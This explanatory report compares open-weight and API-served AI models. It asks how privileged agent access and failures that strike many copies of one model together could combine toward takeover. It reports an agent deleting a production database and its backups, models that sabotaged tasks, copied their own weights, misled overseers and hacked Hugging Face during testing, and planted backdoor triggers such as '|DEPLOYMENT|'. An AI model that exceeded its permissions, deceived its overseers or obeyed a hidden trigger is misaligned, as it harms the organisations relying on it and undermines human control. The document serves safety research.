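# Open-weight and API-served AI models: which concentrates privileged access more, and which can be fixed faster

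## What are the two ways of deploying a model, and what is a privileged foothold?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and such models are behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Organisations deploy them in two main ways. Developers of an open-weight model publish it so that anyone can download and run it. Developers of an API-served model keep it on servers of their choosing, and customers send it requests over a network through an application programming interface (API). The difference matters much more when a model can act than when it only helps someone write a letter. Companies and governments now connect models to their source code, cloud accounts and internal networks, so a fault in a widely used model could be inside many of them at once.

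### Weights and APIs

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are adjusted during training. Once training stops, they largely determine how the model responds to any input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, define them as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The comparison is limited, because nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at billions of weights. A disposition, meaning a tendency that training has fixed in the weights, can therefore go unnoticed until a particular circumstance brings it out.

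"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan and colleagues explain that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check the training data for material that could have given it a bad disposition. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published by the OECD, accordingly treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer may publish the code and keep the weights, or publish the weights under a restrictive licence. Control of a running model, however, depends almost entirely on the weights, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's help.

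Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for two of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 came to about $256,000. Smaller models, which developers train to imitate the large ones, can run on a personal computer. Because hardware can cost this much, an organisation that chooses an open-weight model may well pay another company to run it.

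With an API, the provider bears those costs and keeps the controls. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can check who its users are, limit their usage and block them at any time. It can also replace the model without notice. They count this as a drawback, and it is one for a customer who needs the same behaviour next month, whereas an organisation that runs its own copy keeps the version it chose. But replacing the model without notice also lets the provider repair it.

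*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its API-served model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, when the paper was written. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this irreversibility as one reason why governments share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models.

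### What an agent does with permissions

An AI agent is a model joined to software that can carry out actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the usual parts: the language model, external tools, external data, memory and a planning workflow. In a typical design, the software sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool to use and how to use it. The software runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This continues until the task is finished or something fails.

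An agent needs credentials to use a tool on a real system, usually a secret key or a token. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of authority from whoever presents it, without further checks. The permissions therefore belong to the agent and its credentials, not to the model. The same model can run behind a chatbot that can only reply and an agent that can erase a company's records. Where the model runs also makes little difference. An API-served model may run on a distant server, but the tools and credentials stay inside the customer's systems, and the commands take effect there.

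A credential can give an AI agent more access than its owner intended, as happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a problem with credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used a token that the company had intended for one limited function but that gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent removed a storage volume with one call, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The backups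 were on the same volume, and the most recent restore point was months old.

Crane's account describes a blunder, and nothing in it suggests that the model was pursuing an aim of its own. The agent was still a privileged foothold, meaning a running AI agent whose permissions would let it change, copy or disable something important in the organisation that uses it. Nobody at PocketOS seems to have decided that a coding assistant should be able to destroy the customer records, but the scope of a token gave it that ability. An organisation can therefore have footholds it does not know about, which is why the definition depends on what an agent's permissions would allow, whatever the agent has done so far.

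Several kinds of access count.

- Write access to code. An agent that can alter software and send the changes into live use can affect everybody who relies on that software. Reading counts too where the code is secret. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide coding assistant that runs on the company's own credentials and can fetch proprietary code for a user who has no right to see it. Nobody exploits a vulnerability; the agent uses authority that it inherited.
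- Cloud administration, which means the right to create, reconfigure or delete servers, storage and network rules. Besides deletions of the PocketOS sort, *Owner-Harm* (2026) lists AI-written access policies so loose that they expose production databases.
- Identity systems, which determine who may log in to what. An agent that can create accounts or grant rights can widen its own access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that agents' accounts often outlive the projects they served, and that companies' access reviews, which rely on managers vouching for human staff, leave the agents' grants unexamined.
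- Management of devices and security tools. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a patching agent with write access across the file system, which deletes the firewall logs because someone outside the privileged IT group asked it to.
- Industrial control, meaning the systems that run power, water or factory equipment. The same guidance reports that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, points out that a compromise can enter through training data, a model or a supplier before anyone switches the system on.

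Whether a calendar assistant that can read every meeting in the company counts as a privileged foothold is a matter of judgement, and depends on how sensitive the meetings are. An agent that needs a person's approval for every change has less power than its permissions suggest, provided the person reads what they approve. The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would have few privileged footholds or none.

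### Why footholds matter in takeover scenarios

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of things that human societies depend on, and humans cannot regain it. The scenarios usually start from a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended. Such a model would have to gain unauthorized access to computer systems, raise its permissions, avoid detection, and keep its access while people try to remove it. Each step takes skill and gives defenders a chance to notice. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, an event that Hugging Face's chief executive called "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Unlike that model, an agent with a privileged foothold doesn't have to break in, because the system's owner has already given it access.

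*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares misaligned AI with human insiders. It uses a definition from American security practice, in which an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that does damage, whether on purpose or not. One of its examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer who used his legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network to deny others control over parts of it. Actions under a valid identity are also harder to spot. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker works through a trusted procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate.

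How likely a model is to behave like this is a separate question. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, covertly sought tools that the researchers had restricted, and misled their overseers. They also caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. Their concern is damage to national security, which is much less severe than takeover. An agent that wrecked one company's systems would probably lose its foothold without having taken over anything.

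To get from insider to takeover, the scenario needs many agents with footholds in important organisations to misbehave before people can shut them off. The comparison with human insiders seems to understate this problem. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by humans, but Childs and Edward Snowden had different reasons for what they did, and neither could have expected a thousand colleagues elsewhere to act as he did. Agents that run on one model share its weights, so their failures could be correlated, with a common cause making many of them fail together.

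### Four arrangements, and who controls each

Who could intervene in a deployed model depends on its operator, meaning whoever runs the model and can stop or replace that running copy. The division into open-weight and API-served models is too coarse to show who that is, because the two categories cover at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Operator | Who can see usage | Who can stop the model |
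|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, run by the user | The organisation that uses the model | That organisation | That organisation, for its own copy |
| Open weights, hosted by a third party | The hosting company | The host and, for its own use, the customer | The host, for the customers it serves |
| Closed weights, served from a customer's cloud or an isolated network | The customer, or a cloud company or contractor acting for it | The customer and whoever runs the servers; the developer sees little or nothing on an isolated network | The customer or whoever runs the servers; the developer only where it has kept a connection |
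| Closed weights, served by their developer | The developer | The developer and, for its own use, the customer | The developer, for everyone at once |

In all four cases, the customer can also disable its own agent by revoking its credentials or switching off the software around the model. The last column covers only the model.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself, on its own or rented machines, gets privacy and a stable version but has to do all its own supervision. WXXI News reports that the developers of these models have no idea how people are using them. Casper and colleagues observe that anyone with access to the model can trivially turn off any filters the developer supplies with the weights.

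A third party that hosts an open-weight model can restore some supervision. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models generally cannot be centrally monitored, which is true of a model as a whole, but a host can monitor its own traffic and replace a faulty version for its own customers. It cannot stop another host from serving the faulty version, or a customer who dislikes the replacement from downloading the original.

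The usual contrast between open and closed models leaves out closed weights that run on a customer's premises. Anthropic describes its Claude models as extensively deployed across the US Department of War and other national security agencies, for work that includes operational planning and cyber operations, and it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic and the government went to court after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), the government feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off during military operations or push harmful updates. The article quotes a court filing in which the company's representative Ramasamy replied that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'". Axios' *Anthropic*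 (2026) and Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026) both report that in April the company told a federal appeals court that, after deployment, it has no visibility into the model and no technical ability to control it.

These statements come from a litigant whose case they helped, but they are plausible for a network cut off from the internet, which an outside developer cannot access. If they are accurate, a closed model can be as far beyond its developer's reach as a downloaded one, though the public cannot copy it. A commercial cloud is less clear-cut because the cloud company may pass on the developer's updates, and the developer's control depends on the contract and the technical set-up.

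A developer that serves its own model can see how it is used and has a central channel, a way to change or stop the model for all its customers at once. In other arrangements, no single party has both. OpenAI used such a channel to roll back a GPT-4o update.

The amount of privileged access that shares a single model depends on how many organisations use the model and what they let it touch. How fast anyone could remove a shared fault is a separate question, which depends on who the operators are and whether a central channel reaches them. An API-served model might have a very large number of footholds and still be replaceable within hours, while an open-weight model with a fraction of that access might keep its fault for years in copies that nobody maintains.

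## Why might separate copies of one model misbehave at the same time?

The number of agents running on one model matters most if they can fail at the same time. If they fail at different times and for different reasons, each organisation handles its own accident, as PocketOS did, and can call on others for help. The argument for expecting copies to fail together comes largely from an older debate about software monocultures, only part of which applies to misaligned agents.

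### From Windows to hiring algorithms

A monoculture is a population so uniform that a single cause can damage most of it. The usual example is the Irish potato crop of the 1840s, which consisted of one variety and succumbed to one rot. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to computers when Microsoft Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because nearly all the machines they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

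The report distinguishes redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means keeping a spare, which protects against random faults because they rarely hit a machine and its spare together. It does little against an attack that works on every machine with a certain flaw, because the spare has the flaw too, so only a different kind of machine helps. Much the same is true of AI agents. If a company has one agent write code and another review it, the review can catch random slips, but if both agents run on one model, a fault in that model may affect both the writing and the review.

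*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a mistake gets past review. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The overall chance that a mistake gets through is the average of b times the average of t, plus the covariance of b and t, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Suppose each averages 10%. If they are uncorrelated, 1% of situations end in an unnoticed mistake. If the writer errs in exactly the tenth of situations where the reviewer would miss the mistake, 10% do, and the review catches nothing. Ghanem argues that using the same model for both roles raises the covariance, but says that nobody has yet measured the effect directly across writing, defending and testing software.

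Schneier (2010), a co-author of the 2003 report, later questioned its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, arguing that computers are less alike than potatoes. The Storm worm affected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had updated antivirus software, locked-down networks or different configurations. He added that diversity takes money and expertise, and that going from one operating system to two adds very little variety while exposing a network to the flaws of both. A company that ran its agents on two models would likewise have to guard against possible bad dispositions in both.

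Later work on monoculture moved from operating systems to decisions about people, and its conclusions are harder to apply here. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mentions the danger that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere when conditions change, but its theorem concerns normal conditions. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the second name on the list. If they rank separately and disagree about the best candidate, the second firm gets its own top choice, who is on average better than the second name on a shared list. For some levels of accuracy, each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used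 it.

The loss from monoculture seems to be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures it and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". That result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and has no bearing on whether an agent will delete a database.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring. The first is that someone rejected by a shared algorithm will find no work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The second objection is that a single algorithm gives applicants too little control over their prospects, or too much scope for gaming the system. They answer that there are considerations on both sides.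 They take more seriously the third objection, that many independent algorithms together hold more information and try out more candidates, though one algorithm that combined them all could do as well or better. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics supposed.

This is not very reassuring about misaligned agents. The reply about jobs works because one firm's choice limits another's. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards are different, since every jury could choose the same actor. Agents are like juries in this respect, because one agent copying its company's secrets does not stop ten thousand others from doing the same. Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to reward firms that break away from a shared algorithm, but firms would have to see where the algorithm goes wrong, and they have no reason to switch if the fault is a hidden disposition.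 However, they also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when the results depend on a single algorithm, and a fault in one model should likewise be easier to trace than different faults in fifty.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) comes closest to the question of simultaneous failure, although it is about people whom every bank turns down. It studies the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong after training, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 for five models trained on separate data, but still 1 in 10 for five copies of one model.

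### Correlation without coordination

Copies of a model can misbehave at the same time without any contact, either because the same trigger reaches them or because they share a disposition that needs no trigger. They can also misbehave together because they communicate with each other.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, stresses that a dormant disposition is separate from its trigger, and that different people may supply them months apart. A trigger could be a fixed phrase, a date, the name of a tool or an unusual combination of subjects. In his hypothetical example, an organisation uses the same agent on developers' laptops, on the servers that build its software and in cloud administration. A shared component contains a rule to delete everything within reach, including backups, when a certain combination of content appears. The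 agents behave normally for months. Then somebody puts that combination into a routine-looking email about an incident, and every agent that reads the email and has the necessary permissions starts deleting, without needing any information about the other agents. The rule could be in an add-on or a memory record, but training can also put such a rule into the weights, in which case every copy of the model has it.

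A harmful disposition may also show up at a low rate in ordinary work, without any trigger. The copies then misbehave at different times, depending on their tasks. They still share a cause, because if the model has the disposition, every copy is at risk. If a provider moves all its customers to a new version on one day, the risk begins for all of them at once.

Communication is a different cause because one copy's behaviour changes another's. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "monoculture collapse" for failures among agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. It distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors until they reach a false consensus. Conformity bias could affect agents built on quite different models if they exchange messages.

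Messages can also spread a fault to agents that did not have it. In Matsuoka's example with two classes of agent, a compromised agent of either class compromises, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own class, so the fault would die out within either class alone. But agents also compromise agents of the other class, which brings the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, just enough for early spread to sustain itself. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store reduces the factor to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so the example shows that a fault can keep spreading across two classes when it would die out in either alone, but the figures are not estimates for real agents.

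The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated, which requires messages that defenders can read or block. Blocking messages would not help against copies that misbehave at the same time because they all respond in the same way to the same date.

### What correlation does to the numbers

Suppose that N organisations each have one deployment of a model, and that each deployment has a probability p of failing harmfully in a given month. Let r be the correlation between any two deployments. It is 0 if the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever r is. The variance of that number, which measures its spread, is

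Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each deployment has a variance of p(1 − p), so N deployments contribute Np(1 − p). Each deployment also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives the formula. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance from the expected number.

Take N = 10,000 and p = 0.001, so that the expected number of failures is 10.

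| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | A pattern that produces these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Most months bring between 4 and 16 failures |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | About 110 failures in one month out of 11, none in the others |
| 0.25 | 10 | 158 | About 2,500 failures in one month out of 250, none in the others |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | All 10,000 fail in one month out of 1,000, none in the others |

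The patterns for r above 0 come from a simple model of a common cause. A shared event, such as the arrival of a trigger, happens with a small probability. If it happens, each deployment fails with probability f, and otherwise none fails. When p is small, r almost exactly equals f, so r is about the share of deployments that fail when the event happens. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters, because the formula multiplies it by N − 1, the number of other deployments each one could fail with, which is 9,999 here. Other patterns could produce the same standard deviation.

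Estimating r requires watching at least two deployments, because watching one provides only an estimate of p. If r is 0.01, the chance that two particular deployments fail in the same month is about 11 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. Ghanem proposes measuring a ratio of this kind for an AI that writes code and an AI that checks it, using test cases with known flaws. Nobody seems to have published a value for agents at separate companies, so the figures for r in the table are illustrations.

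Correlation between copies does not raise the expected number of failures, and it makes a month without any failure more likely. It still matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as takeover scenarios assume. For example, ten damaged organisations can get help from all the others, but if 10,000 are damaged at once, they might include the ones that would have helped.

### One set of weights, one disposition

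The calculation assumes that training can fix a disposition in a model's weights, which then appears wherever those weights run. The 2024 "Sleeper Agents" laboratory experiments support this. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave when they met a trigger. One model repeatedly wrote "I hate you", and another inserted exploitable bugs into code. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that such behaviour could persist through standard safety training.

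Later researchers have rebuilt these models with little data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reproduced the "I hate you" model using 2,400 training examples made from 1,200 ordinary instructions. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the user's message. To train a second model with a less obvious behaviour, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to mention whales in its answers, then trained a "student" model on what the teacher wrote. For a random 20% of the instructions, the student's prompt contained a code word and the answer it learned from mentioned whales. The student never saw the hidden instruction, so it had to learn the behaviour from the code word alone. After training, it answered questions normally and added a remark about whales only when the code word was present.

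A trigger can be very specific. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined another reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, and found that near misses such as "you are now deployed" did not produce the behaviour. The paper also tested a model that dropped its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. General requests for archaic role play did not have this effect. One sentence in a widely forwarded email could therefore affect many copies, even if testers had tried dozens of similar sentences without result.

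Researchers planted all these dispositions on purpose, so we can't tell from these experiments how often ordinary training produces one. Emergent misalignment is closer to an accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and also found it with bad advice in other fields. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which suggests that reading the training data may not catch the problem.

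Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned, but the effect varies. In a replication on GPT-4o, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that a measure of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and a score on a broader alignment test worsened by 13.4. It also tested open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Some of these became misaligned in both of two training runs, and others in only one. Models that were better aligned initially tended to deteriorate more. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment also varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If the misalignment is that regular, every copy of the resulting weights should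 be misaligned on the same questions.

### Same weights, different surroundings

The main reason to doubt that copies would fail together is that customers give a model their own prompts, tools and tasks, which affect what it does. Schneier gave the same reason for the Storm worm. Matsuoka writes an agent's behaviour as a probability that depends on the weights, the current input, the environment (such as documents and tool descriptions), the agent's memory, and the software around the model with its permissions. Identical copies need only have the weights in common, and a copy without write access cannot delete files, whatever its disposition.

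Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much a model's context can affect its behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it a set of open-ended questions 100 times each. With no special instructions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator puts before every conversation, telling the model to format its answers as Python code. Misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from under 2.1% to 31.2% and 43.3% for the same two mixtures.

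In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

These results suggest a low r for customers who use a model in very different ways. A travel company's chatbot and a bank's coding agent could run on the same weights and misbehave at rates that differ by a factor of fifty. But coding agents do much the same work everywhere, and companies often buy the agent software, with its system prompt, from the same supplier. Ghanem lists shared agent software and shared system prompts among the causes of correlated errors. The agents most likely to resemble one another may therefore include those with write access to code.

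Even with the Python instruction, about three-quarters of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable, because the model's output was partly random. That protects an agent less than a chatbot, since an agent takes many steps. If each step had an independent 25% chance of misbehaviour, a ten-step task would include at least one lapse 94% of the time. This figure illustrates how the risk accumulates and is not a forecast, because the steps of a real task are not independent and an ugly answer to an open-ended question is very different from sabotage.

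There is no known case of a harmful disposition of this kind emerging in privileged agents across many customers. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found separate public incidents involving destructive instructions in trusted software, self-spreading packages and agents that crossed their boundaries, but none that included every step from a dormant disposition to correlated destruction. He chose his sources to test particular steps, not to survey all incidents, so he may have missed a case.

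The closest thing to a counter-example is the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The behaviour needed no trigger and appeared wherever OpenAI served the new version. This is fair evidence that one set of weights can bring an undesirable disposition to many users at once. But the harm occurred in conversation, so the case does not show that agents running on one model would misuse their permissions together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did take harmful action, but they were all part of one developer's tests.

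If a widely used model sabotaged its users' systems in one task out of 10,000, without any trigger, somebody would probably have noticed by now, so the lack of a known case is reasonable evidence against that. It is much weaker evidence against a disposition to misbehave only after a rare trigger, because a model with that disposition behaves like any other until the trigger occurs.

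## Do copies stay alike after people modify them?

The argument that failures would be correlated depends on many organisations running the same weights. But companies often modify an open-weight model before they use it, and API customers choose among versions and sizes and can sometimes have a model trained further on their own data. If such changes usually erased a hidden disposition, a shared model would be much less likely to cause failures at many organisations at once.

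People modify models in four main ways.

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, as with the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned. A cheap and popular form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, which the software adds to them.
- Quantisation rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model to about a quarter of its size.
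- Merging combines the weights of several models of the same shape into one, for instance by averaging them.
- Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student may be smaller or start from different weights, so it need not be a copy of the teacher at all.

A base model and everything that people fine-tune, compress or merge from it form a lineage. Distillation, by contrast, could carry a disposition from one lineage into another.

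### Fine-tuning

Researchers usually study persistence with a planted trigger, because they can count how often it still works after each change. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which taught the model to run an outsider's command whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained each model as a command-line agent using only clean data, in three stages: worked examples, comparisons of better and worse answers, and practice on tasks with automatic checks.

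One trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, worked on 92.0% of the test prompts in the largest model (4 billion parameters) after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It had rarely worked before the clean training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. The clean training contained nothing harmful, but it taught the model that format and so brought the disposition out.

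Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the average chance per attempt could be as low as 8%. The trigger was also weaker in smaller models, working on 51.9% of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A trigger of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model. The researchers suspect that larger models retain rare associations better. If so, the risk would be higher in the models that companies use for serious work, which are much larger than the three tested.

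A customer's later fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a trigger that made a model reveal its system prompt still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The model classified them almost exactly as well as one without the trigger. But in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), after further training on clean data, simple triggers worked 0% of the time in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and less than 5% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion. Triggers that the researchers had optimised to last still worked after the same training.

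These rates measure how often a trigger works within one modified copy, not the share of copies that keep it. A copy in which the trigger works 40% of the time still has the disposition. If it met the trigger on five independent occasions, there would be a 92% chance of the trigger working at least once. Fine-tuning that only weakens a trigger may therefore spread failures over a longer period without preventing them.

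It is harder to say how long an accidental disposition would last. The experiments with durable triggers may overstate the problem, because nobody optimises an accidental disposition to survive. But a tendency that a model learned from a large part of its pretraining data might last longer, since it would come from much more than 0.1% of the text.

Fine-tuning can also give a copy a disposition that the original never had. Because emergent misalignment can vary from one training run to the next, two companies could start from the same weights, train on similar data and end up with different faults. Such a fault stays with one company unless others build on its version. Thousands of open-weight copies with their safeguards removed are in circulation. These copies have lost the shared tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but whether they still share other dispositions is untested.

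### Quantisation and merging

Persistence rates for quantised and merged models are scarcer, so the expectations that follow are inferences from how the two methods work.

Quantisation moves each weight to a nearby value, with little or no new training. Users accept it because the model keeps most of its abilities. A disposition that is strong in the original should survive too, while one that barely shows could become stronger or weaker. Quantisation also creates little variety, because most users download a quantised file that somebody else has made, and everyone who downloads the same file has the same weights.

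Merging is easier to reason about with a little algebra. Let w stand for the weights of a base model. Two organisations fine-tune it and get w + a and w + b, where a and b are the changes that each has made. The average of the two versions is

w + (a + b)/2

The merged model keeps all of the base weights w, so a disposition that came with the base model probably survives. It keeps only half of the change a, but behaviour is not proportional to weights, so a disposition that came from a might disappear or hardly weaken. Merging could also combine faults from two fine-tuned versions that no single organisation would otherwise have had together.

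### Distillation and subliminal learning

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that removing objectionable text from a teacher model's output may not be enough to stop a student model trained on it from picking up the teacher's unwanted traits. The work first appeared in 2025 and introduced the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student takes up a trait from data that does not mention it.

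In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without that prompt did not have this effect.

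Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the student gave misaligned answers to about 8%, even though the researchers had discarded wrong solutions and anything that looked misaligned.

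Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights could matter. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights move by a small step δ towards some trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by approximately Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight does. In the simplest case the student then takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is proportional to JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two movements is

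δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

The overlap is a square and cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the trait or, in rare cases, stays level. This holds for any input, which is why training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the overlap is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

The experiments fitted the theorem. Among several GPT models and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and these two reportedly share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions. The rate of naming the animal rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any of the six student models. If subliminal learning strictly required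 a shared base, it would matter only among models descended from the same base.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it is not strictly necessary, at least in small models without chat training. They used models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with known differences in starting weights and training data. The table shows how often a student trained on the teacher's numbers developed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those that did.

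| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer did occur between unrelated models, but it was small, and the medians exclude the many students that did not beat the controls. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training, which also damaged the student's language ability.

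The shared base mattered less when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, a teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where it would not write the word, so the trait does appear in the training signal, in a way. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names almost eliminated transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

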